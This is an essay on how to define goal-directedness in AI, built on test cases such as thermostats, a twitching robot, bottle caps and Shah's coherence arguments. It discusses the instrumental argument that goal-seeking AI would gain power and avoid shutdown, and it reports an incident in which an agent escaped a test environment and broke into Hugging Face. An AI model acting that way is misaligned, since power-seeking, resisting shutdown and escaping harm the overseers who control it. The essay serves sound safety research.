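# Thermostats, bottle caps and fires as test cases for goal-directedness in AI

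## The thermostat: is a thing an agent if treating it as one predicts it?

People say that a dog at a closed door, a chess program and a river flowing to the sea are all trying to do something. Writers on AI risk call a thing "goal-directed" if such a description is true of it. A goal-directed thing acts to bring about some outcome, but people disagree about exactly what that requires.

The dispute matters because a well-known argument for worrying about advanced AI, the instrumental argument, depends on it. Suppose an AI system makes plans to reach some goal, such as designing a cheaper battery. Money, computers and influence over people would help it succeed, and being shut down would stop it. The same is true if the goal is to win lawsuits or prove theorems, so a system that plans for almost any goal has a reason to gain power and avoid being switched off, even though nobody gave it those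 aims. This reasoning applies only to systems that have goals, so anyone who uses it needs to explain which systems have goals in the sense the argument requires.

Simple objects are good test cases for a definition of goal-directedness because everyone already knows how they work. A definition fails if it wrongly includes or excludes something. If "goal-directed" meant "moves towards a fixed end point", a stone rolling downhill would qualify, and the definition wouldn't help identify dangerous machines. But a counterexample refutes a definition only for people who agree that it gets the case wrong. A defender can instead accept that the stone has a very modest goal. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett argued for roughly this view of the thermostat.

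### Three ways to predict a thing

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argued that beliefs are objective, but that one can detect them only by adopting a certain strategy for predicting behaviour and seeing how well it works. His position takes something from each of two rival views. On one, whether a person has a given belief is a fact inside the head that science could find, like whether the person has a virus. On the other, it depends on who is judging and why, like whether the person has style.

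He compared this strategy with two more familiar ones. Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its material make-up and the laws of nature, as a cook predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on springs or batteries. But if somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that assumption fails and one has to go back to physics.

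The intentional stance predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out which beliefs the thing ought to have, roughly the truths that are relevant to its interests and that it could have learned from experience. The predictor also works out which desires it ought to have, which for people start with survival, food and comfort. The prediction is that the thing will do whatever serves those desires, given those beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers that estimate if the thing's behaviour doesn't fit it.

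Dennett (1971) first set out the scheme in *Intentional Systems*, with a chess computer as the main example. The best programs of the day were too complicated for their designers to predict by following the code. An opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to play it. A programmer rewriting the computer's program would use the design stance, and a repairman who found the computer unplugged would use the physical stance.

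In that early paper, Dennett claimed only that people could predict such a machine by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he thought it made no difference what one called the things ascribed. Ten years later he went further, holding that being a believer in the fullest sense is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and voluminously.

### The lectern, the lightning and the clam

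This definition is so broad that it seems to include everything. Dennett himself gave an extreme example, the lectern in the room where he was speaking. If the lectern were a rational agent that believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would keep still, and it does. Dennett denied that this correct prediction makes the lectern a believer. Everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and picked the belief and desire to fit, so treating it as an agent added no predictive power.

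Treating lightning as an agent works slightly better. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, so you can protect an underground water pump by giving the lightning a better, more obvious path. Someone who knows very little physics can save a pump with this advice. The strategy also works on clams. Once a clam "believes" there is danger, you can expect it to stay shut until something convinces it otherwise.

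Dennett admitted that his examples were a mixed collection that included metaphors and perhaps some frauds. But he refused to separate the real believers from the things people merely find it useful to treat as believers, because he thought only an arbitrary ruling could finish the sorting. He started instead from the fact that the strategy works at least a little on clams and lightning, perhaps for the wrong reasons, and not at all on lecterns.

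### Building up a thermostat

Dennett treats the thermostat more carefully than the paper's other examples. He begins by granting it, half in jest, about six beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the boiler is running or idle, that the room is too hot or too cold, and that starting the boiler is the way to warm the room.

A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so Dennett strips the beliefs he attributes to it of their content, leaving only a belief that the A is too F or too G, and another that doing K will make the A more F. Nothing inside the device determines what the letters stand for. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different inputs and outputs, so its state concerns a particular boiler only because someone connected it to that boiler.

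He then gives the device an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, and an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is. He gives it enough geography to conclude that a place is probably cold if it is Winnipeg in December. He lets it choose the boiler fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition makes the inside of the device more complex. A general-purpose eye, for example, needs far more machinery than a shiver detector. The additions also let the device reach the belief-like state "the room is cold" in several ways, and use it as a premise for several further conclusions.

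All this narrows what the letters could mean. Nobody could now install the device on a train and expect it to hold the speed steady. If someone did move it, its sensors would detect the change and put it into a different state. Eventually only one reading of its states is left in practice, though never in principle, and Dennett is then content to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this room. He does not require anyone to find a representation inside it first. We interpret some internal state as a representation only after discovering that the intentional strategy works, and we do so because that state helps regulate the behaviour.

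Dennett argued that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it, and that people differ from thermostats only in degree. But he was just as firm that the difference is very large, so understanding a thermostat's inner organisation is very little help in understanding a human being's.

For the instrumental argument, the important point is how far a thermostat is from a more sophisticated agent. None of its six beliefs concerns its own off switch or what a second boiler would allow it to do. The argument therefore doesn't apply to the thermostat, even if we call it an agent, as Dennett in effect does.

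### Nozick's Martians

The test that excludes the lectern seems to make a thermostat's beliefs depend on who is predicting its behavior. An engineer can follow the mechanism directly and gains nothing by talking about its beliefs, so the thermostat would have beliefs for the householder but none for the engineer. Dennett found this intolerable, and the philosopher Robert Nozick had shown him that the same problem could extend to people. Nozick imagined Martians who are such good physicists that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can calculate the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead from the motions of particles, without ever thinking of a broker as wanting anything. From their point of view, it seems, we would have no beliefs either.

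Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something real. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of the fingers and every vibration of the vocal cords. But countless other movements and sounds would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who does not see this has missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

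Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between an Earthling and the Martian. A woman answers the telephone, says that her caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. The Earthling overhears her and predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only by computing every junction and near collision on the route, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett noticed that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who bets against an Earthling already treats that Earthling as having beliefs. He used the flaw to argue that beings who predict and communicate cannot avoid taking the intentional stance towards themselves.

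People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work doesn't depend on their choice. This argument works well for stockbrokers but much less well for thermostats, because it relies on there being many physically different ways to do the same thing, and an ordinary thermostat has about one.

### Bennett's unity condition

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett turned that difference into a requirement, which he called the unity condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposed that talk of beliefs and wants is legitimate only where it unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common.

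His example is an animal in water that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it meets a trace of a certain chemical. A single kind of stimulus produces a single kind of movement, which explains the behavior without any need for belief. A second animal gets food in many ways, prompted by different sights and smells. These cases have no single stimulus or movement in common, but in each one the animal could do something to get food, or its surroundings closely resembled ones in which it could, and it did what would get food in surroundings of that sort. (The clause about resemblance allows for mistakes, such as snapping at a bit of bark.) Since we cannot describe this pattern without mentioning food, we can say that the animal wants food. We can also make predictions that we could not get from chemistry, for instance that it will go after a particular rabbit somehow.

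Like the tentacled animal, the thermostat has a single mechanical explanation that covers everything it does. Bennett granted that the justification for talking of beliefs comes in degrees, but he said that some things don't qualify at all, and he thought the thermostat was one of them. He suspected that Dennett partly agreed, because Dennett had written elsewhere that a very simple mechanical explanation does count against an elaborate intentional one.

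Dennett and Bennett disagree only about the simplest systems. Dennett's enlarged thermostat, with its eye and ear and its dealings with fuel merchants, would easily pass Bennett's test, because it detects cold in several ways and responds in several ways. Bennett seems to me to have the better argument about the simplest systems, or at least the more useful rule, because it gives an observer something specific to look for, which is different means to the same end in different circumstances. Dennett's rule requires only that the predictions come true.

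### McCarthy, Searle and the hunk of metal

The computer scientist John McCarthy defended ascribing beliefs to thermostats before Dennett's paper appeared. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he held that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He added that it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

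McCarthy agreed that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and admitted that he was partly trying to provoke. But he thought the beliefs should be consistent, arise from observation and lead to action that serves the goal. He also thought one should ascribe only as many as are needed to explain the behaviour, so stones get none. He found it hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats.

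He also remarked that thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms, and that the three beliefs vary less from one thermostat to another than the machinery does. This remark bears on Bennett's later objection. The beliefs give a kind of unity across devices, but the design stance captures it just as well, because all of the devices turn the heat on below one temperature and off above another.

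The philosopher John Searle rejected this view in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), which argued that running a program is never enough for understanding. He took McCarthy to be saying that a hunk of metal on the wall has beliefs in exactly the sense that our spouses and children do. Searle granted that people speak of thermostats as perceiving things, but only because tools are extensions of human purposes. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this refutes itself. If thermostats have beliefs, livers might too, and the theory could no longer distinguish minds from other things.

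In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never meant to ascribe beliefs to all machinery. He thought we should do so only where it is the best way to express what somebody knows about a system. For example, if a child is told that a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly expect the furnace to turn off. McCarthy compared the thermostat, as a trivial case, to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs arithmetic to count no things or one thing, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

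The reply answers the charge that belief would be everywhere. It does not meet Searle's demand that the difference between minds and other things lie in the systems themselves, since "what somebody knows" depends on who that person is. Searle said openly that he was asserting his starting point without argument. Much of the dispute can stay unsettled here, because a machine that reliably found ways to prevent its own shutdown would be just as hard to stop if Searle were right and it believed nothing.

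### The stance in AI safety

The 2021 post *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, written during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, explained Dennett's paper in detail to AI safety researchers. Its main proposal is to ask how far it makes sense to consider a given system an agent, on the information available, instead of debating whether future AI systems will or won't "be agents".

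The post applies this to an imagined future language model that, with the right prompt, behaves very much like an agent. If nobody can explain the behaviour as well in any other way, either from the model's training to continue text or from the workings of its circuits, then the model with that prompt really is an agent, and there is no further question about whether it is one. If researchers later understand the mechanism perfectly, the system stops looking like an agent, or the agent description becomes one of several ways to model it.

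That last step goes beyond Dennett, who answered Nozick that a perfect physicist who ignored our beliefs would miss a real pattern. The post keeps his point that how well the stance predicts a system is objective, but it makes agency depend more on the observer. That is a problem for a safety argument, since a system does not become less dangerous when one team understands its circuits and another doesn't.

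The stance is also harder to apply to AI than to people. Under Dennett's rules, the predictor starts with the desires a system ought to have, and everyone knows roughly what those are for a human being. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* notes that no comparable list of desires exists for an AI, whose possible desires range far more widely, so the predictor has to infer the AI's beliefs and desires from each other.

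Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar conditions is even harder. The instrumental argument concerns what a system would do once it had a real chance to gain power, but observers may have to infer its goals from behaviour in situations that offered no such chance. A description in terms of beliefs and desires can fit everything a system has done so far and still fail in a new situation, much as the design stance fails for the clock full of helium. The post recommends understanding the mechanism as the best guide to how a system will respond to new inputs. A thermostat's mechanism is easy to understand, so we can predict what it would do if it were connected to a second boiler.

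## The twitching robot: does maximizing a utility function show that a thing has goals?

Dennett's test for whether something is an agent depends on how well someone can predict its behavior by treating it as one. Decision theory seems to offer a more exact test, because it describes a rational agent with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. To maximize expected utility, an agent calculates the average of these numbers for each available action, weighted by how likely each outcome is given that action, and takes the action with the highest average. If we could show that an AI does this, it would be natural to say that it has goals.

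Some people worried about AI risk thought we could show that the risk exists knowing only that the AI is very intelligent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah set out and attacked their argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). The argument starts from the fact that inconsistent choices can make you give things up for nothing. The example in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) is a person who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. This person would pay, say, a cent to swap an apple for a quince, another cent to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to get the apple back, ending up with the same apple and three cents less.

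A very capable AI could notice and fix any inconsistency in its choices that we could notice. It might leave one alone if fixing it would take more resources than the inconsistency wasted, but then we couldn't exploit it either. So its choices should look consistent to us, and therefore like those of an expected utility maximizer. Many people think such a maximizer is dangerous if its utility function is even slightly wrong.

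Shah accepted that a superintelligent AI would look like a maximizer, but denied that this shows it has goals. He was disputing the claim that intelligence alone is enough to give an AI goals. He did not deny that people are likely to build AI systems with goals, which is a separate argument about what engineers want.

### What the theorem assumes and yields

The best-known result behind the argument is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent with preferences among lotteries, such as a 50% chance of outcome A, a 20% chance of B and a 30% chance of C. The theorem has four assumptions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences don't go in circles. If it prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B to the agent. And if it prefers one lottery to another, it still does after we mix the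 same third lottery into both in the same proportion.

Given all this, we can assign a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average. Suppose A gets 10, B gets 4 and C gets 0. An even gamble between A and C averages 5, so the agent prefers it to getting B for certain. One number per outcome is enough to describe the agent's choices among infinitely many lotteries.

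But the theorem puts no limit on which outcomes get the high numbers, and it assumes from the start that the agent has preferences. If nothing in the world is uncertain, the assumptions about gambles have no effect, and the only remaining requirement is that preferences don't go in circles. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) objects to an earlier step in the argument, pointing out that none of the theorems usually cited states that an agent who fails to maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another it could have chosen.

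### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's main point is that every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function. Take any policy, meaning a full rule stating what a system does after every possible history. Then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The system scores 1 at every step just by doing what it does anyway.

Suppose a random number generator drives a robot's motors, and the robot's first three moves are left, right, right. We can write a utility function that gives one point for each move that matches this sequence. The robot scores 3, and the seven other possible sequences score at most 2, so by this measure the robot is a perfect maximizer. But if the generator had produced right, left, left, we would have written a different function that gave that sequence the 3. We have to know the moves before we can write the function,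 so it can't help us predict them.

The construction needs a small change if the robot's moves affect how long it runs. Suppose left, right, right takes the robot off the edge of a table, while a different first move would leave it with ten more turns. The robot could then give up one point now and earn more later. A co-author of an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this out to Shah and suggested a function that gives 0 at every step after the robot departs from the policy. Shah had assumed that the robot runs forever, in which case either version works.

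The trick depends on scoring whole histories, not just the state of the world at one moment. Katja Grace, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), gave the example of a trip to Paris. A traveller who pays to fly there and back has spent money to end up in the same place, just like the fruit trader. But the traveller hasn't been cheated, because they wanted to see Paris and come home. If we score histories, the fruit trader might also have wanted that series of swaps. Utility functions over snapshots of the world would rule out more behavior, but Shah thought they leave out things people care about, and he saw no reason to assume that an AI would have one.

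### The twitching robot and the "A" agent

Shah gave three examples of things that maximize a utility function without having goals in any ordinary sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Nobody can exploit any of them, and it's hard to see what exploiting the twitching robot would mean, since there is nothing it wants to keep.

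One commenter worried that the robot might be a threat, because it can't twitch if it breaks down, so it might want resources to keep itself going. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be dangerous, but motors connected to random numbers aren't trying to do that. If the robot breaks, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns 1 to breaking at that moment.

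One objection is that the argument was about intelligent agents, and these don't seem intelligent. Shah replied that they could be intelligent in principle. The twitching robot might contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the robot does. He agreed that nobody would build such a thing. But the original argument was supposed to work without assumptions about what people would build.

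Someone might try to find the robot's preferences by asking how it would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. Shah pointed out that we could ask the same about a thermostat or a rock. If we reply that a rock can't choose, we need an account of choosing that includes AI systems but excludes thermostats and rocks. Dennett would include the thermostat, but an account that does so doesn't help someone who wants to use it to identify dangerous machines.

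The fact that a system maximizes some utility function therefore doesn't, alone, support the instrumental argument. As Shah noted, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, an early statement of that argument, defines an AI as something with goals and derives utility maximization from that. The warning about slightly wrong utility functions also assumes that the system has goals. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and the only error is that it gives 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe, the resulting harm is a sore toe. Shah made an exception for systems that calculate with an explicit utility function. Such a function would have to be fairly simple, and he expected simple ones to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

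### Goals as predictions about new situations

Shah's preceding post in the same series, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses minimax search, which works through the possible continuations of the game and picks the move with the best result, assuming that the opponent also plays as well as possible. The other looks up each move in a large table that covers every position. Both make the same moves.

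Now reverse the winning rule, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses. The search program reads the new rule and still plays perfectly, while the table program goes on making its old moves and loses to almost anybody. Shah's proposal is that a system has a goal if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This connects goals to the danger, because a human reaching for the off switch is a new circumstance for the AI. (He treated gathering power as a consequence of having goals and not as part of the definition.)

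A reader objected that somebody must have pursued a goal to fill in the table. Shah agreed, but said that the goal need not be inside the program. In his proposal, "human well-being" should count as a goal and "pick actions that start with A" should not, but he admitted that he didn't know how to state the difference in theory. Without some restriction on what counts as a goal, the lookup table also has one, which is to follow the table.

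Whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour in new circumstances also depends on which circumstances we mean. The search program can handle a new rule because it takes the rules as input, but it would do nothing to stop someone from unplugging it, because the game it searches doesn't include plugs. The goal of winning predicts only its moves on the board. The instrumental argument applies only to a system whose goal still predicts its behaviour when someone tries to turn it off.

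Shah also worried that saying a thing "has a goal" may only reflect our ignorance of how it works. Before Darwin, people explained complex organisms by an intelligent designer. The mathematics of natural selection later let biologists make much more detailed predictions, such as how long an evolutionary change should take. Similarly, OpenAI Five, a program that plays a video game, learned by playing against itself. Someone who knows this can predict that it never met certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. They couldn't predict this just from knowing that it is trying to win.

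A claim that an AI has a goal could mean that we can predict its behaviour accurately from the goal, or merely that we have no better way to predict it. In the second case, we shouldn't be confident in forecasts of what the AI would do in extreme situations, including forecasts that it will seize power.

### When utility maximization is the best model

In December 2019, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed the important connection. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he argued that since we can always model a thing as a utility maximizer, what matters is whether that is the best way to model it.

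Fernandez gave two senses of "best". One is about effort, which he illustrated with a chess program, as Dennett had. The other is about the length of the program that predicts the system. One program that predicts the twitching robot just prints "twitch" over and over. Another simulates the whole world and picks the action with the highest utility, where utility is 1 for whatever the robot's twitches in fact cause. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling it as a maximizer. The choice of programming language changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount.

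This answers the construction well because it shows what is wrong with a utility function read off from the behaviour. Fernandez then argued that the instrumental argument applies to most systems we can best predict in this way.

Shah replied that many of his relatives can best predict their laptops by treating them as having goals, and asked whether they should worry that the laptops will take over the world. His objection works against the version about effort, which depends on who is predicting, but not against the version about length, since the shortest program that predicts a laptop presumably doesn't model it as having goals. But the version about length is hard to use. As another commenter noted, to tell whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximizer, we would have to work out how it behaves and compare that with what various maximizers would do. By then we could probably see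 directly whether it would deceive us.

Other reviewers of Shah's post defended the theorem, saying he had mistaken its purpose. They said the argument had always been that an agent with goals must maximize expected utility to pursue them well, and that nobody was trying to derive the goals themselves. Shah agreed that this argument is sound and said he had deliberately left it alone. He had written the post because well-known talks and essays left readers with the impression that the mathematics implied goals. He also said he had become more inclined to expect powerful AI systems to have goals, because he now thought current training methods were more likely to produce such systems.

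### Does coherence still push towards goals?

Grace thought Shah's conclusion was logically true but misleading about what to expect. Even if consistency rules out no behaviour, it can make some behaviours much more likely than others. And being able to explain a series of actions as consistent doesn't show that the thing doing them is consistent inside.

She imagined a twitching creature called Alex whose real preferences conflict, even though some utility function fits its twitches perfectly. If Alex can notice the conflict and fix it, it will, and its behavior will change. She compared this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We expect the second car to drive off eventually.

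Her more realistic example is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that can't be used for the morning classes. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it wants its owner to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently each time, it has a reason to change. The people who made it also have a reason to change it, and a more consistent competitor would have an advantage over it.

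Grace guessed that such changes usually make a thing more goal-directed. A creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls will probably settle on about twelve, rather than start wanting to ride dolphins or make one exact sequence of purchases. It will then waste less effort working against itself, and so pursue its goals more forcefully.

She didn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts lists what has to hold before a system changes itself. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely loss must be large enough to bother with. The system must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good. Humans still make inconsistent choices about gambles after hundreds of thousands of years.

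Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that Grace never explained what preferences inside a system are, apart from a tendency to favour certain outcomes, which is itself a description of behaviour. He compared utility to a video game character's "health points". You could prove theorems about health points, and they have something to do with health, but they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

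Shah answered that Grace had assumed a creature that already cares about something. She largely agreed, and they settled on the view that consistency can push a system with weak goals towards stronger ones, but probably doesn't push a system with no goals towards having any. Grace suggested changing "imply" in Shah's title to "entail", which it now uses, because people often use "imply" to mean "make likely".

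### Training as the missing premise

The dispute resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing had helped to spread the coherence arguments, said that Shah had missed how they work in practice. He argued that almost any training process that grades an AI on later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles. Training would therefore remove a preference for histories with circular trades, even though one can imagine an AI that holds it infinitely strongly. As evidence, he cited a July 2026 incident, reported in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), in which an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. He thought an AI full of odd preferences about individual steps could not have done this.

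Another commenter answered that this supplies the premise Shah had asked for. The case for danger needs a reason to think that the AI cares about outcomes, and then an argument that a capable agent of that kind will seek power. Training on outcomes is a good reason, but it is a prediction about what developers will do and what their methods will produce, and it doesn't follow from any theorem about consistent preferences.

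The logic of this reply seems right. The random robot's moves would survive training only if the graders happened to reward the sequence left, right, right, and a grader who wants a parcel delivered won't. Companies are therefore unlikely to build robots like Shah's examples, as he had said himself, but that prediction comes from knowing about the grader.

A participant who doubted that AI systems must care only about outcomes described a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils only want the prices to show their favourite funny numbers and don't care about finishing with lots of fake money, so nobody takes the many easy profits. Someone replied that those pupils would soon run out of money and that whoever traded consistently would take over the market, but that depends on at least one pupil wanting the money.

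## The bottle cap: is a thing an optimizer if an outcome depends on it?

The people who train an AI choose which outcomes to reward, but not how the trained system achieves them. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan worried about a programmer who trains a neural network to earn a high reward without knowing that the network has started optimizing on its own. The network might choose actions that score well on some other measure that has so far risen and fallen with the reward. Once the programmer puts the network to use, that measure could stop matching the reward, and the network could bring about strange and unwelcome outcomes.

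Filan therefore wanted a definition of "optimizer" that someone could check against a program's source code before running it. A definition like Dennett's doesn't help, because someone who has the code can compute what the program will do without assuming it pursues a goal.

Under another natural definition, a system optimizes a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. Filan gave two counterexamples to this definition.

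### The cap and the liver

Abram Demski, another researcher, came up with the first example, a bottle cap, in a conversation with Filan. The cap keeps in water that would probably evaporate or spill if the cap were missing, loose or leaky. By the definition, the cap optimizes for water being in the bottle. Filan thought this was wrong, because the cap is just a rigid object, and the optimizer was whoever designed it.

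He admitted that the cap is not a fully convincing counterexample, because one definition of this type may avoid it. *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) measures how small a target a process hits. It ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one that happened. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that fraction. If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, the optimization power is 10 bits, and if one in a million is, it is about 20.

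Yudkowsky added that we should describe something as optimizing only if no better description avoids the idea. We don't need to say that a coin wants to come up heads if we can say that it always does. Similarly, "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of a bottle cap than an account of what it optimizes. He called this condition epistemic, since a powerful enough mind, like Nozick's Martians, wouldn't need to treat people as optimizers either. Filan was uncomfortable with the condition because he thought a program should still count as an optimizer if it pursued something badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code.

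His second example, the liver, is too complicated to be ruled out in the same way. If Filan's liver stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, so his bank balance depends on it. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would make him much richer. His liver therefore meets the definition of an optimizer of his bank balance. Filan thought it more correct to say that the liver removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals for digestion, even though this description predicts its behavior less exactly.

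One reader replied that both things come from real optimizers with related aims, a designer and evolution, so perhaps the definition picks out anything "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that, by that reasoning, the Earth's crust would be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns.

Another reader suggested that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two ways to act on it, and use what it senses to choose between them so that some quantity tends to rise. This rules out the bottle cap, which senses nothing and can do only one thing. It also rules out the liver as an optimizer of the bank account, because the liver senses only the blood. But bubbles rising through water also qualify if we say they have the "option" of going another way, so the definition still depends on what counts as choosing, which was Shah's question about the rock.

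A third reader imagined a superintelligent bottle cap, equipped with manufacturing arms and dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on too, but the superintelligent one would succeed in far more environments, including ones where people were trying to get it off. This seems to be the difference that matters for safety, but it is hard to measure because someone has to decide how to count environments. A critic pointed out that a boulder does better than a person in plenty of tasks and settings.

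### The Go master behind the chair

The cap and the liver satisfy the definition without optimizing the things in question. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan (2024) found the opposite, optimizers that don't satisfy the definition. He adapted a thought experiment about moral responsibility in which Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. She doesn't know that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided not to. She seems responsible even though she couldn't have done otherwise.

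In Filan's version, he plays the board game Go reasonably well, imagining the results of various moves and choosing those that make a win more likely. The champion Shin Jinseo stands behind him, unseen, ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing terribly. Removing Filan would therefore make his side more likely to win. The definition implies that he isn't optimizing for a win, and may even be optimizing for a loss, although he is obviously trying to win.

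A commenter doubted that the example works. If Filan cared only about his side winning, failing to let Shin play would be a mistake, and if he wanted to win by himself, he is doing well at that. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the commenter granted that such mistakes are hard to handle. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a room with a button that destroys beautiful paintings, but everyone has given her excellent evidence that it creates them. If we judged her button-pressing only by its effects, we would think she hates paintings, so we need to know what she believes to tell what she wants.

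### Looking for a search inside

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues used the bottle cap to argue for defining an optimizer by what happens inside it. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. A cap doesn't search for anything, though its designer searched through possible tools for one that would hold water in. Similarly, a training process searches for settings that make a network good at classifying images, but the resulting network generally doesn't search for anything.

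One can still say that a bottle cap maximizes an objective, that of behaving like a bottle cap. Hubinger and colleagues called this neither interesting nor useful. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot relies on the same trick.

In 2021, on his podcast AXRP, Filan asked Evan Hubinger why the definition of an optimizer wasn't based on behaviour, since training mostly selects for behaviour. Hubinger answered with the example of a network that learns to solve small mazes, each with a green arrow at the exit. The network might have learned to head for the exit or for the arrow, and nobody can tell which by watching it in training. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere in the middle, one kind of network would go to the exit and the other to the arrow. Hubinger argued that to predict which kind will result, one has to consider which internal mechanisms training favours.

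This is the kind of definition Filan had asked for, but it's hard to apply. On AXRP he described a badly written maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" stands for the length of the path, and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it. The program finds the shortest path, but anyone who read only the names would think it finds the longest. Hubinger agreed that the real objective is the reverse of the labelled one. A trained network doesn't have labels. Hubinger said he had no idea how often networks contain a search, and guessed that most at the time did not. Today's language models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This can look like a search, but it is different from running a search algorithm inside the network.

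Search may not be the right thing to look for, either. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a system with an internal search would have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective. Shah thought it was neither. In a review of his own 2018 post, Filan still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but he knew of no definition that let people tell from a system's mechanism whether it was an optimizer.

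### Flint's optimizing systems

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) considers the whole system, including whatever is being changed, instead of looking for the part that does the optimizing. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, suppose builders are sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If someone knocks down a wall at night, the builders put it back up, and the chamber still ends up containing the house.

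Flint's simplest example is a short program that finds the square root of two by searching for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope at its current estimate, which is 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts 0.001 times that slope from the estimate. If the first estimate is 1, the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. It keeps rising, but more slowly as it approaches 1.414.

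Now suppose someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this to an important variable. Here the slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, which is already closer to the root.

Flint wrote that the first estimate can be any number at all, but the code doesn't bear this out. Each step multiplies the estimate by 1.008 − 0.004x², which lets us work out what happens from different starts:

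| Starting estimate | What happens |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and about 15.9 | It settles on the positive root, 1.414 |
| Exactly 0 | The slope is zero, so the program stops at once with the wrong answer |
| Between about −15.9 and 0 | It settles on the negative root, −1.414 |
| Between about 15.9 and 22.4 | It first jumps to the negative side; a start at 20 goes to −11.84 and ends at −1.414 |
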